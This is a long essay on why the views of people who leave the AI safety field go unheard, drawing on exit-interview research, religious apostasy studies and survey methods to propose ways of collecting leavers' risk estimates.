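To explain this, he quotes a colleague at Samotsvety, his forecasting group, who said that people who hear the case for AI risk and think it absurd go and do something else rather than spend years as dissidents in the field. The colleague compared them with people who reject Christianity and so never become full-time critics of its theology. Because believers write most of the books, a fair-minded reader who counts the arguments will find that believers seem to be winning.

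Suppose 100 people look into AI risk and split evenly. Fifty are unconvinced and leave after 20 hours of thought each. The other 50 are convinced and stay, and each spends 100 hours a year on the arguments. After five years, the convinced have spent 25,000 hours and the unconvinced 1,000, so one side's case has had 25 times as much work even though opinion was evenly divided.

This also weakens any departure statement a doubter does write. The community has probably met her objection before, and somebody will have a reply ready. Sempere had heard keen believers say that every newcomer has a different objection and that they can answer each one. He thinks this is misleading, because nobody has collected all the objections and weighed them together. His Samotsvety colleague accepted that doubters' arguments would probably look weak if they had to explain themselves on the spot, but the same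 people might have a much stronger case after years of work.

The argument doesn't show that AI risk is low. The colleague pointed out that defenders of evolution, who were right, also built up many replies to creationists. Sempere worried that he might have talked himself into a position where no argument about AI could change his mind.

A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied in the comments that one would also expect many arguments for AI risk if the danger were real, because people would accept correct arguments and pass them on. The staff member added that MIRI's history counted against the idea that it stood to gain from gloom. Its founders set it up to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, and changed course when they decided that advanced AI was dangerous. Their first big donor, Peter Thiel, stopped giving after a few years because he had come to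 find them too gloomy about humanity's prospects.

Earlier in the exchange, Sempere had remarked that nobody drew a salary from a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute". The MIRI employee replied that doubters do not lack resources, because machine learning is a much larger field than AI safety and its researchers have every incentive to argue that their work is harmless. The employee thought that if selection effects favour either side, they probably favour the sceptics, at least among intellectuals, but that a reader could overcome the bias with a little more searching because the arguments on both sides were public.

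The point about numbers has some merit. If 10,000 machine-learning researchers each gave the question two hours, they would spend 20,000 hours on it, nearly as many as the convinced side in the example above. But most of them would spend those hours on the same few objections, and none would get far enough to notice, as a specialist would, that the third reply to the second objection depends on a doubtful assumption. The MIRI employee also conceded that academics and machine-learning researchers have reasons to avoid the subject altogether, which is close to Sempere's point.

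People who worked in AI safety for years and then stopped believing might have new objections because of that experience, but they gain the least from writing them down. The MIRI reply is more convincing about outsiders' arguments than about theirs.

### Contracts and whistleblower law

Some leavers keep quiet because they have promised to. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company, refused, although his shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares, and it released former employees from the promise unless the company had made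 the same promise to them.

While those terms were in force, outsiders couldn't tell a leaver with no complaint from one who had signed. The secrecy clause made this worse because a leaver who had signed couldn't explain her silence.

Non-disparagement clauses mostly restrain people who think a company is reckless, since a former employee who says AI is fairly safe is hardly criticising an AI company. Confidentiality rules are more likely to restrain people who doubt that AI is dangerous. For example, a researcher might lower her estimate of the risk from 15 to 3 per cent because a model behaved better in unpublished tests than she had feared. She could publish her new estimate, but she couldn't describe the evidence without breaking her contract.

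Whistleblower law does little to protect leavers who publish their reasons. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who report a problem, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act. The report has to go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act on it. The European Union's whistleblower directive also covers former workers and sometimes protects people who go public, but it too deals with breaches of the law.

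A researcher who has found evidence of *less* danger has nothing to report under rules like these. An alarmed leaver is only partly protected, because a magazine essay or a post on X isn't a report to the attorney general. California's Act doesn't list outside research groups as permitted recipients, and OpenAI complained that the three researchers it dismissed had, among other things, passed information to one. Mediafax's Romanian report, *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, says the three called their dismissal terrifying for those who remained. OpenAI's head of research told staff that the company doesn't fire people for raising concerns. Whoever is right, a cautious employee will probably now think harder before writing anything.

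### Lessons from former members of religious movements

Sociologists of religion have studied a similar problem for decades, because journalists and courts often learned about new religious movements from former members who spoke in public. In *The Politics of Religious Apostasy* (1998), David Bromley distinguished ordinary defectors, who negotiate their exit with the group and leave quietly, from whistleblowers and from "apostates", who join a group's organised opponents and campaign against it. In his account, a leaver's role depends partly on who outside the group is ready to receive her. A movement with active enemies will produce more public critics, since the enemies offer a leaver an audience, new friends and a way of describing what happened to her.

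Surveys suggest that former members who campaign against their old group are unusual. In the 1980s, Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left controversial groups. About two-thirds said the experience had made them wiser, and fewer than one in ten said the group had duped or brainwashed them. Trudy Solomon surveyed former members of the Unification Church, popularly called the Moonies, and found that those with more contact with the anti-cult movement described the church more harshly. Massimo Introvigne found that most of the former New Acropolis members he surveyed in France had not become its opponents.

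Being untypical doesn't make the public critics wrong. Benjamin Zablocki compared accounts from people who had left communal groups with those from people who had stayed, and found the leavers about as reliable. Solomon's result may have arisen because anti-cult activists taught people to be bitter, or because people who were already bitter sought out the activists.

AI companies now have organised critics of the kind Bromley described. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Coxon spoke outside its headquarters, where protesters were demanding a ban on AI systems that build their own successors. Leavers who doubt the danger of AI also have possible allies, since some investors and politicians would welcome a former safety researcher who called it exaggerated. If Bromley is right, more of these doubters should speak publicly as that side becomes better organised. Those who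 do might be no more typical of quiet doubters than Coxon is of everyone who leaves an AI company.

### What a useful statement would contain

A departure statement doesn't have to be an essay. Four or five sentences would tell a community more about a leaver's beliefs than most of the famous resignations have done:

> When I started in 2022, I put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 15 per cent. When I left in 2026, I put it at 3 per cent, mainly because I no longer think a model could hide its aims through months of testing. I also left because I wanted to live nearer my parents, but I would probably have stayed if my estimate hadn't changed.

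Her estimate on leaving lets her colleagues include her in the average again, and comparing it with her estimate on entry shows whether she changed her mind. If she had given 3 per cent both times, the field would never have convinced her, and her colleagues might ask whether they had heard her objections. A fall from 15 to 3 per cent suggests that she learned something, or thinks she did, while doing the work.

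Both figures must refer to the same event and the same date, or nobody can compare them with anyone else's. Published figures rarely meet this standard. Hubinger gave a chance of extinction within ten years, and Hinton gave a chance of catastrophe. Geoffrey Irving's figure of about 50 per cent, which he repeated in *Time* in October 2026, was for the chance that building AI smarter than humans eventually destroys humanity. Because these figures measure different things, their average would have no clear meaning.

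Colleagues can check her main reason, which concerns whether models can hide their aims under long testing. Knowing her other motives stops them from reading too much into her departure. People are poor judges of what they would have done in other circumstances, so the last sentence of the example deserves less weight than the figures.

A short statement also changes the calculation that kept the doubter quiet. It might take her half an hour and cost her £300 in total, mostly in awkwardness, instead of £4,000. If it helped each of her 400 colleagues by only £10, the total benefit to them would be £4,000. Counted at a tenth of its value, that benefit is worth £400 to her, which exceeds the £300 cost even if writing the statement brings her no relief. A leaver who no longer cares about the field at all will still write nothing unless somebody asks her.

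## How far can exit interviews be trusted?

In an exit interview, an employer asks a departing employee why she is leaving. She usually talks with someone who represents the organisation in the last days of her job, though some employers send a questionnaire instead. Employers mostly hope to find faults they can fix before more people leave. In Hirschman's terms, they are trying to get some voice from people who have chosen exit.

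People who run exit interviews tend to believe what they hear. In *Human Resource Practitioners' Perceived Usefulness of the Exit Interview Process*, Johns surveyed 57 personnel staff in Australia, and 90 per cent thought leavers were at least somewhat honest. Her sample was not random, since she began with ten practitioners and asked them to pass the questionnaire on to people they knew. Most researchers who have tested the interviews are much less confident.

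### What a leaver risks by being honest

A researcher who has resigned from an AI safety institute gains little by telling her manager that his main project is pointless. She won't be there to benefit if he changes it, and she may lose a good reference or the chance of coming back if he takes offence. *Discussion Willingness in the Exit Interview* (Giacalone, 1988) lists other reasons for holding back, including fear of retaliation, reluctance to get colleagues into trouble, and a belief that the supervisor doesn't care.

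Some of these fears are reasonable. Johns lists references and job leads among the things an exit interview is supposed to provide, so the leaver may be asking for a favour in the same meeting where she is invited to criticise. Nearly half of Johns's practitioners said their organisation put a transcript on the employee's file. Deale, Stalcup and colleagues (2008), in *The Use of Exit Interviews in the U.S Lodging Industry*, telephoned 94 American hotels. Of the 62 that held exit interviews, 11 used the results to decide whether to rehire the person.

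The interviewer may also be the person the leaver most wants to complain about. At 18 per cent of those hotels, the leaver's own supervisor conducted the interview. The share was far higher in *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees' complaints*, a German survey by König, Richter and Isak. Of its 164 respondents, 67 had been given an exit interview when they resigned, 54 of them by their direct supervisor. Both groups of researchers found participants partly through personal contacts, so neither figure is representative of a whole country.

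Leavers don't hold back equally on every subject. Giacalone, DiBattista and Duhon (1988), in *Assessing Intended Employee Behavior in Exit Interviews*, asked 99 employees in New England how they felt about 12 aspects of their jobs. The employees then rated how much of those feelings they would express to a personnel specialist in an exit interview, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Four of the topics show the pattern:

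| Topic | Willingness of people with more positive feelings | Willingness of people with more negative feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate supervisor | 4.26 | 3.48 |
| Company rules and policies | 4.39 | 3.62 |
| Pay | 4.22 | 3.88 |
| Location of the job | 4.12 | 4.09 |

People who disliked their supervisor or the company's rules were significantly less willing to talk about them. For pay and location, the difference was not statistically significant. Pay and location therefore seem safe to complain about, and a leaver with several reasons can mention those and omit the rest without lying.

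The ratings also suggest that candour falls without disappearing, since even people with negative feelings scored above the midpoint of 3. But these employees were imagining an interview, with no manager in front of them and no reference at stake.

### Do leavers later give a different account?

Researchers usually test exit interviews by asking the same people again after they have left, when they have less to lose. Lefkowitz and Katz did this in 1969, comparing the reasons people gave in exit interviews with those they gave in a later questionnaire. According to König and colleagues, the two matched only weakly, and leavers appeared to have withheld opinions and given more respectable reasons in the interview. König and colleagues also report that Zarandona and Camuso found similar distortion in 1985.

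In research from the 1970s, Hinrichs compared three sources of reasons for the resignations of professional staff: interviews by the company's managers, interviews by an outside consultant, and questionnaires that the personnel department mailed out afterwards. Giacalone and colleagues report that over three successive years, the distribution of reasons from the managers' interviews did not correlate significantly with the one from the questionnaires.

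This result may be less bad than it sounds, because a correlation between two lists of reasons has only as many data points as there are reasons on the list. With ten reasons, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so two lists could overlap a fair amount without reaching significance. But Hinrichs's result does rule out treating the managers' interviews as a reliable substitute for the questionnaires.

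In *Meaning and Measurement of Turnover*, Campion (1991) studied a related problem, the accuracy of an employer's official records. His sample was everyone who left a regular job at one university in 1987, except for a few groups such as people who had died. The official record was a form on which the supervisor chose a single reason for leaving before the university released the final pay cheque. In March and April 1988, Campion sent questionnaires to the leavers and their supervisors, asking for the main reason and any other important ones. He told the leavers not to feel bound by what they had said when they left.

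For 278 departures he had all three sources. At least one reason was common to all of them in 67.6 per cent of cases, but they agreed on every reason in only 24.9 per cent. Campion published the share of reasons in each category, from which it is possible to work out roughly how often each one came up:

| Reason | Official files | Supervisors | Leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay or a better career opportunity | 85 | 110 | 112 |
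| Moving away | 42 | 54 | 47 |
| Lack of promotion | 3 | 11 | 31 |
| Working conditions | 1 | 16 | 35 |
| Supervision | 1 | 1 | 44 |
| All reasons, including others | 278 | 388 | 464 |

Leavers mentioned pay even more often than it appeared in the files, and they added reasons that the files had no room for. The records were mostly incomplete, and their omissions were lopsided. About 44 leavers blamed their supervision, while the supervisors mentioned it about once. Yet supervisors gave at least one of the same reasons as the leaver in 97.5 per cent of cases, so they generally knew some of why people had left. Campion also noticed that the form required a written explanation for sensitive reasons such as dissatisfaction with supervision, which gave supervisors a further incentive to tick something else.

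Supervisors filled in the forms in Campion's files, so these were not exit interviews, but they are still relevant to any employer who lets a manager summarise why somebody left. His figures probably understate the bad feeling among leavers, since he did not send questionnaires to 35 people whose departures were especially sensitive, and 38 per cent of the leavers he could reach didn't reply.

In all these studies, the later account may not be the true one. Campion heard from people between three and 15 months after they left, and he says he can't tell whether the extra reasons had been on their minds at the time. Their memories may also have changed, like those of Hirschman's emigrants, who remembered the old country as worse than it had seemed when they lived there. When two accounts disagree, at least one is incomplete or wrong, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

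### Does it help to change the interviewer?

If fear of the manager is the problem, someone else could ask the questions. Giacalone tested part of this idea by asking 99 workers to imagine they had resigned from their current job. Each imagined having either good or bad feelings about the company, and either liking and trusting the personnel manager or disliking and distrusting them. The workers then rated how freely they would discuss the same 12 topics.

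Feelings about the interviewer mattered much more than feelings about the company. Workers who were told to like and trust the personnel manager were significantly more willing to discuss eight of the 12 topics. Their average willingness to discuss job stress, for example, rose from 2.94 to 3.93. Feelings about the company significantly affected willingness to discuss only one topic, the job itself. Willingness to discuss some topics, including pay and location, again hardly changed.

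Giacalone concluded that using a stranger as the interviewer would probably do little good, and suggested letting leavers choose their interviewer. But none of the workers he studied imagined being interviewed by a stranger. A neutral outsider might get less candid answers than a trusted colleague but more candid ones than a distrusted boss. An article in Quirk's, a market research magazine, describes leavers who told an outside research firm that they would have been less candid with company staff. However, the firm was describing its own service, and people may tell any interviewer that they are being especially frank.

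Confidentiality is the other obvious remedy. Deale and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Feldman and Klaas, which found that people gave their reasons more accurately when the employer kept exit questionnaires confidential and used the answers only in aggregate. But among soldiers leaving the US Army, being identifiable had no consistent effect on how much they distorted their answers or how many questions they skipped. Perhaps some people don't believe a promise of confidentiality, and others have nothing to hide.

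Employers can make a promise of confidentiality hard to believe. Vanderbilt University's *Exit Interview Questionnaire* first tells leavers their answers will be confidential, then asks for their name, department, job title and supervisor. The personnel office may keep that promise, but a leaver who is about to criticise that supervisor has to trust that it will.

### The missing comparison with people who stayed

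Even if every leaver told the whole truth in an exit interview, their answers could still lead the employer to fix the wrong thing, because people who stay may have the same complaints.

In a hypothetical hospital with 500 nurses, 100 leave in a year. In their exit interviews, 60 of them complain about night shifts and 20 about childcare, so the director starts with the night shifts. Then she asks the 400 nurses who stayed the same questions.

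| Complaint | Leavers who made it | Stayers who made it | Share of complainers who left | Share of other nurses who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night shifts | 60 of 100 | 240 of 400 | 20% | 20% |
| Childcare | 20 of 100 | 20 of 400 | 50% | 17% |

Nurses who disliked night shifts were no more likely to leave than anyone else. Nurses with childcare problems were about three times as likely to leave, though fewer leavers mentioned childcare than night shifts. The director could not have learned this from exit interviews, however honest the leavers were.

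*Evaluating Reasons for Nursing Turnover* (1981) made this comparison with real nurses. For one year, in the same hospital population, researchers asked nurses who resigned for their major reasons and also ran a panel study, in which they questioned everyone in advance and then saw who left. The study concluded that exit interviews alone gave an overly simple and misleading picture of why nurses resigned, because they included no nurses who stayed and no information from before the resignations. The panel was more informative, but its lessons for managers were more complicated. Hospitals apparently kept relying on interviews, since Fottler et al. (1995), in *Evaluating Nurse Turnover*, wrote that these were often the only relevant data most hospitals had.

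Comparing leavers with stayers can also miss causes that affect everyone. If night shifts wear all the staff down equally, abolishing them might reduce resignations across the hospital, even though leavers dislike them no more than stayers do. The comparison identifies who is more likely to leave, but to find out what would make them stay, the director would have to change something and see what happened.

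Anyone who counts doubters among people leaving AI safety can make the same mistake. In the invented community of 1,000 described earlier, 30 of the 110 leavers were doubters. If all 30 said so in honest exit interviews, a reader might conclude that doubt had driven them all out. But the community had 200 doubters, and if they had left at the same 10 per cent rate as everyone else, 20 would have gone anyway. By that estimate, doubt accounts for about ten of the departures. Making the estimate requires knowing how many doubters stayed, and exit interviews cover only the people who left.

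### Who should interview a leaver from AI safety?

People who leave AI safety organisations presumably have the same reasons to be tactful as people who leave any other employer. Those who have come to doubt the danger have an additional reason. Suppose a researcher leaves an institute partly because a technology company in her home city offers twice the salary, and partly because she now thinks the risk is about 2 per cent. If she mentions only the salary and the city, everyone will wish her well. If she adds that she has stopped believing in the problem, she implies that her manager may be wasting his career.

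AI safety researchers might still admit doubt more readily than employees elsewhere admit a grievance against a manager. They state probabilities to one another all the time, and many pride themselves on welcoming disagreement. None of the studies above looked at people leaving over a belief, so it isn't clear which consideration is stronger.

The employer can organise an interview most easily, because it knows when someone is leaving, and a research manager can ask a doubter exactly which argument failed to convince her. But she needs a reference from her employer, so she may hold back. If she does speak, the wider field may hear less from her. König and colleagues found that people given an exit interview were less inclined to complain about their former employer, and they think the conversation makes people feel fairly treated. Their survey can't establish that, because employers were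 also more likely to offer an interview to people who resigned graciously. But if they are right, a doubter who has explained herself to her manager may feel she has done her duty and never write anything that other researchers could read.

A funder could collect answers from many organisations, and it has good reason to ask whether its money supports work that the people doing it no longer believe in. But leavers may find it even harder to be frank with a funder than with a manager. A researcher who goes independent may need a grant from the same foundation, and one who is leaving the field for good may worry that her answer will lose her old colleagues their funding. These worries grow as the field depends more on a single funder.

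An outside body, such as a university survey team with no grants or jobs to offer in the field, removes most of these threats. It would have to rely on employers to say who had left, and to gain the trust of leavers who didn't know it. Its interviewers might also not understand a technical objection well enough to ask a follow-up question. To deal with this, they could record the estimate themselves and let the leaver choose a specialist to hear her argument, much as Giacalone suggested for interviewers in general.

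Numbers this small make anonymity difficult, whoever does the asking. If an institute of 30 people loses four in a year and reports that three left for better pay and one thought the danger exaggerated, everyone there will guess who the fourth was. The institute could wait until it had ten answers, but then it would publish only every two and a half years. Ten such institutes that pooled their answers through an outside body would have about 40 a year, enough to publish an average without exposing anyone. A detailed quotation might still identify a leaver who had publicly argued for a low estimate of the danger.

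Some AI safety organisations may well ask departing staff about their beliefs in private, but the wider field cannot use any answers that stay in personnel files.

### Asking for an estimate instead of a reason

The question "Why are you leaving?" requires a leaver to judge what caused her own decision. If salary, a long commute and growing doubt all played a part, she may not know which of them was decisive. "What is the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100?" is a difficult question about AI, but she can answer it by reporting what she thinks now, without working out her motives.

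The second question also avoids two of the problems above. A researcher who leaves for a higher salary and puts the risk at 2 per cent would appear under "pay" in a file like those Campion studied, with no record of her doubt. If the interviewer asks for an estimate, her 2 per cent is recorded whatever she says about the salary. Stayers can answer the same question, so their figures can be compared with hers.

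An estimate isn't proof against tact, though. In an institute where most people say 15 per cent, a leaver who thinks 2 might say 5 to spare her manager's feelings. The damage depends on how far leavers shade their answers. In the earlier example of 100 members, the 80 stayers averaged 23.8 per cent, the 20 leavers 11.7, and the whole group 21.4. Let k be the fraction of the gap between leavers and stayers that the leavers hide. The error that remains in the group's average is then

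k × 0.20 × (23.8 − 11.7)

If the leavers hide a third of the gap, they report an average of about 15.7 per cent, and the estimate for the whole group is 22.2 per cent. That is 0.8 points too high, compared with 2.4 points if nobody had asked them. In this example, asking leavers improves the estimate unless they conceal the gap completely.

They might also exaggerate it. Someone who has given up a career in AI safety may want to feel that the danger was never great, and someone who has resigned in protest may want it to look enormous. In this example, doubters can distort the group's average only so much, because a probability can't fall below zero. If all 20 leavers said zero, the average would come out 2.3 points too low, which is about as bad as ignoring them. Alarmed leavers can exaggerate much more, since one whose real estimate is 30 per cent could say 90.

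An estimate given in the last week of a job can't show whether a change of mind led to the departure or followed it, unless the organisation also has earlier estimates from the same person. The leavers with the strongest feelings may also decline to be interviewed, since 72 per cent of practitioners in Johns's survey said that taking part was voluntary. People who only write on forums don't get exit interviews at all.

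## How would a survey of former members recover the missing estimates?

A survey could reach people some time after they left, when they are less likely to need a reference, and could include forum members, who never get an exit interview. Its organisers would list the people who have left, ask each one for a risk estimate, and ask those who stayed the same question.

### Deciding who has left

The organisers need to define a former member before they contact anyone, or they could adjust the definition to suit the answers. They can base the definition on records of what people did. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, surveyed more than 1,200 lapsed editors for a strategic plan it was preparing in January 2010. *Letter from the Wikimedia Community Health Task Force* (2010) reproduces an invitation from that month, in which Wikimedia said it had noticed a gap in the recipient's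 editing and asked for five minutes of their time to help explain why people stop contributing. Wikipedia logs every edit, so the foundation could see when each person had stopped editing.

Another way is to ask people whether they have left. *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 8,937 American adults by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Pew asked people which religion, if any, they had grown up in and which they had now, then compared the answers. It didn't need a list of former Catholics, because about 30 per cent of American adults have left their childhood religion. Former AI safety researchers are much too rare for this method. If 1,000 of America's roughly 270 million adults had left the field, a random sample as large as Pew's would have about a one in 30 chance of including any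 of them.

A survey of former members of the AI safety field therefore needs a list of people to contact and a rule for who counts as a former member. The rule might include anyone who spent at least six months in paid or funded AI safety work and has done none for the past year. A researcher who moves from one safety team to another wouldn't count, but one who moves to a company's coding team would. The organisers could put people who finished a training course but never found a job in the field in a separate group.

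It would also be worth asking each person whether the list is right about her. In May 2025, Pew Research Center asked people to confirm the religious identities they had given in February, and 8 per cent didn't. Pew found that including these people would have made little difference to its results. But if some people dispute a three-month-old record of their own religion, a list that strangers compile from old web pages will surely contain mistakes.

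### Finding the people who belong on the list

Training programmes have lists of who was in each cohort, some funders publish their grants, and web archives keep old copies of staff pages. Even combined, these sources leave people out, and the organisers can estimate how many with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the programmes supply the names of 300 former members, the grants and staff pages supply 200, and 100 names appear in both sets. The organisers then have 400 names in all. The programmes' names include half of the people in the other set, so they probably include about half of all former members. That would make about 600 former members, about 200 of whom are in neither set.

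This works only if being in one set doesn't affect anyone's chance of being in the other. Programmes help their alumni get grants and jobs, so the two sets probably overlap more than they would by chance, and more than 200 people are probably missing. The list would also include hardly any of the people who only wrote on forums. To reach them, a forum's administrators could message everyone who once posted regularly and has since stopped, much as Wikimedia did.

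### Wording the question

Leavers and stayers should get the same question in the same few weeks, because dramatic AI news could change everyone's answer. The question also has to name an event and a date, as do the figures in a useful departure statement. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, expects people who read a question's terms to be able to agree, before and after the event, on whether it has happened. By that standard, "What is the probability that AI causes human extinction by the end of 2100?" still needs a note on what counts as causing it. Someone might answer 3 per cent if extinction by a virus that a terrorist used AI to design doesn't count, and 6 per cent if it does.

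Respondents should be able to type any number, including decimals. If they could only tick a box marked "0 to 5 per cent", a leaver who meant 4 per cent would give the same answer as one who meant 0.001 per cent, though the first estimate is 4,000 times the second.

A short follow-up question about reasons would also help, if people can give more than one. Pew asked those who had left their childhood religion to rate each possible reason separately. Alper and colleagues found that 46 per cent called no longer believing the religion's teachings an extremely or very important reason for leaving. Other common reasons were that the religion hadn't been important in their lives and that they had gradually drifted away (38 per cent each). Pew also asked those who had stayed for their reasons, and 64 per cent said that believing the teachings was an important one.

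The most common reason for leaving was lost belief among those who now had no religion (51 per cent), and feeling called to a new faith among those who had joined another religion (48 per cent). An average estimate for everyone who has left AI safety could mix doubters who now work for banks with alarmed people who now campaign, so the survey's organisers should record where each person went. The comparison with religion is limited, because few people are born into AI safety.

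### Anonymity and the need to link answers

As with exit interviews, an outside body such as a university survey unit could hold the answers. If the unit collects no names, nobody can trace an estimate to a leaver. But then it can't tell who hasn't replied, so it has to send every reminder to everyone, and it can't link a person's estimate of 3 per cent this year to their estimate of 15 per cent last year.

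The survey could divide the information between two offices. The first would hold the names, each with a random number, and send out the invitations. The second would hold the estimates under those numbers and tell the first only which numbers it had received estimates for. Neither office could match a name to an estimate without the other's help.

Some leavers won't trust that arrangement either. They could make their own code from facts that don't change, such as the day of the month they were born, two letters of their mother's first name and the last digit of their first phone number. If they give the same code each year, the unit can link their answers without knowing their names. But people make mistakes, and if each of the three parts has a 5 per cent chance of differing between two years, about 14 per cent of the pairs won't match. A former colleague who knows a leaver's birthday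 and has met her mother might also recognise the code.

The invitation has to describe these protections without scaring people off. In 2008, Couper, Singer and colleagues posted questionnaires to 8,000 Americans with 20 versions of the covering letter, for *Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation*. Some letters gave a one-in-ten chance that somebody would connect the person's name with their answers, and others gave one in a million, but this made no significant difference to how many people replied. The response rate was significantly lower, at about 26 per cent compared with 31 per cent, when letters that gave a chance of disclosure also described possible harms, such as a spouse discovering an affair.

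The questionnaire's topic mattered more than either. Of the people sent a questionnaire about leisure, 41 per cent returned it, compared with only 18 per cent of those sent one about money. A risk estimate is probably not sensitive for someone who has become a teacher, but it may be for a doubter who still hopes for consulting work from her old institute. If worry about exposure discourages people from replying, it will probably discourage more doubters than believers. Couper and colleagues advise against stating the size of the disclosure risk in an invitation, and say that the best way to reassure people has yet to be found.

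### What ten replies out of 20 are worth

Suppose the survey unit traces all 20 leavers from the invented community of 100, and ten of them reply. Six say 2 per cent and four say 15 per cent. The 80 stayers have answered too, with a mean of 23.8 per cent. Before the survey, with 20 answers unknown, the worst-case bounds for the original group's mean were 19.1 and 39.1 per cent. Now only ten are unknown. The 90 known answers add up to 1,978, so the new bounds are

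1,978 / 100 = 19.8 per cent, if all ten silent leavers would have said 0

(1,978 + 1,000) / 100 = 29.8 per cent, if all ten would have said 100

The range has halved, from 20 points to 10. In a group of this size, each further reply narrows the range by another point, whatever the leaver says.

To get a single figure, the organisers have to assume something about the ten leavers who did not reply. The simplest assumption is that they resemble the ten who did, whose mean was 7.2 per cent. That makes the original group's mean 20.5 per cent, which is below the true 21.4. The estimate is too low because the only two leavers who would have said 60 per cent are among those who did not reply, whose true mean is 16.2. Ignoring the leavers altogether would have given 23.8, so the survey reduces the error from 2.4 points too high to 0.9 points too low.

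The organisers wouldn't know the true figure, so they would do best to publish several results and let readers judge the assumptions:

| Assumed mean of the ten silent leavers | Mean of the original 100 |
|---|---|
| 0% (lowest possible) | 19.8% |
| 7.2%, like the leavers who replied | 20.5% |
| 23.8%, like the stayers | 22.2% |
| 100% (highest possible) | 29.8% |

A reader who finds both middle rows plausible has a range of less than two points, which is narrow enough for most purposes.

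### Weighting the replies

Weighting makes a more detailed assumption, that the leavers who replied represent everyone who left in the same period. Suppose the list shows that 12 of the 20 left within the past three years and eight left earlier. The unit found the recent leavers more easily, and eight of the 12 replied, six with an estimate of 2 per cent and two with 15. Only two of the eight earlier leavers replied, both with 15 per cent. Each recent reply therefore stands for 1.5 people and each earlier one for four. The leavers' weighted mean is 9.2 per cent, and the whole group's is 20.9, closer to the truth than 20.5.

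The organisers now have to assume only that silent leavers resemble the people who replied and left at about the same time, rather than everyone who replied. Statisticians call answers "missing at random" when people with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to reply whatever they believe. The organisers can't check this assumption from the replies, because they would need the missing answers.

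Weighting also can't recover an opinion that no respondent expressed. None of the ten who replied gave more than 15 per cent, so no set of weights could put the estimated mean for the silent leavers above 15 per cent, although their true mean is 16.2.

Pew Research Center weights its survey responses in several stages. It starts from each person's chance of being recruited, adjusts the sample to match known figures for the American population, and adjusts again for people who skipped a particular survey. Then it trims the most extreme weights so that nobody's answers count for too much. The invented survey would also benefit from trimming, because if one of the two earlier leavers had said 60 per cent instead of 15, that answer alone would have raised the whole group's mean by 1.8 points. But nobody has population figures for people who have left AI safety, so the organisers can weight only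 by what their list records, such as the year someone left or the programme she attended.

### Going after the people who didn't reply

Pew sent its online panel members up to two reminders by e-mail and two by text, and called those who take surveys by phone up to six times. It paid people between $5 and $20 to take part, with more for groups that are harder to reach. Of the 9,531 panel members it invited, 94 per cent replied. A follow-up letter to people who haven't replied may achieve much less. After their experiment, Couper and colleagues wrote to 5,284 people who hadn't returned the questionnaire and asked them to tick their reasons on a postcard. Only 7 per cent sent the postcard back.

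With a small budget, the survey unit could pick five of the silent ten at random and put all its remaining effort into reaching them. Suppose it reaches all five, and three say 2 per cent, one says 15 and one says 60. The bounds narrow to 20.6 and 25.6 per cent. Because the five were picked at random, they can represent all ten, and the unit doesn't have to assume that reluctant leavers think like willing ones. The estimate for the original group becomes 21.4 per cent, which is the true figure.

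This was partly luck, because a random five would include exactly one of the two alarmed leavers only five times in nine. The estimate would typically be about 20.3 per cent with neither of them and about 22.5 per cent with both. The method also loses its advantage if some of the five still refuse to answer. Someone who won't give a figure might at least say whether hers is above or below 5 per cent. If she says below, the organisers know her figure to within five points instead of 100.

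The unit should publish the response rate at every stage, because one figure can mislead. Pew's 94 per cent covers only people who had already joined its panel. The rate falls to 3 per cent when Pew counts everyone who declined to join or later dropped out. Likewise, 1,200 replies from lapsed Wikipedia editors would be far more impressive if Wikimedia had invited 1,500 people than if it had invited 20,000. A survey of people who have left AI safety should report how many people were on the list, how many had a working address, how many replied, and how many former members the list probably left out.

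Readers must also be able to find the results. In a discussion on The Signpost (2010), Wikipedia's community newspaper, one reader asked where Wikimedia kept the statistics from its planning project, and whether a page called "Former Contributors Survey Results" was the one being referred to.

### What a leaver remembers

A one-off survey can record what a leaver thinks now, but the example depends on what she thought when she was a member. If she left four years ago and never wrote her estimate down, she will probably work backwards from her present view. Suppose she put the risk at 15 per cent when she joined, 3 per cent when she left and 1 per cent today. If both memories have moved halfway towards today's figure, she will report 8 per cent on joining and 2 per cent on leaving. Her estimate fell by 12 points, but the survey will show a fall of six, and her old colleagues may conclude that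 she had always had doubts, when in fact she had shared the typical view and something had changed her mind.

A former member may also want to justify her decision to leave, as Hirschman thought emigrants did. Someone who gave up a career in AI safety might prefer to remember having had serious doubts, even if she left only because her contract ran out.

Pew's data show how hard it is to detect such effects afterwards. Alper and colleagues found that 84 per cent of people who remembered a mostly positive religious childhood still had the same religion, compared with 24 per cent of those who remembered a mostly negative one. Bad experiences may have driven people out, but the researchers point out that people who leave may also come to remember their upbringing more negatively. Pew asked about childhood only once, when respondents were already adults, so its data can't separate the two explanations.

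### A yearly record

A panel would avoid most of this by asking people while they are still in the field. The survey unit would record each person's estimate when she joins and again every January, using the same question. It should wait until a programme has accepted her before asking the first time, since applicants may give whatever figure they think the selectors want. When she leaves, the unit will already have her most recent estimate, even if she never answers another e-mail.

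In the invented community, suppose all 80 future stayers and 16 of the 20 future leavers answered a survey in the January before the departures. The missing four would have said 2, 2, 15 and 60 per cent. The original mean must then lie between 20.6 and 24.6 per cent, even if no leaver replies after going. The one-off survey, which half the leavers answered, gave a range more than twice as wide.

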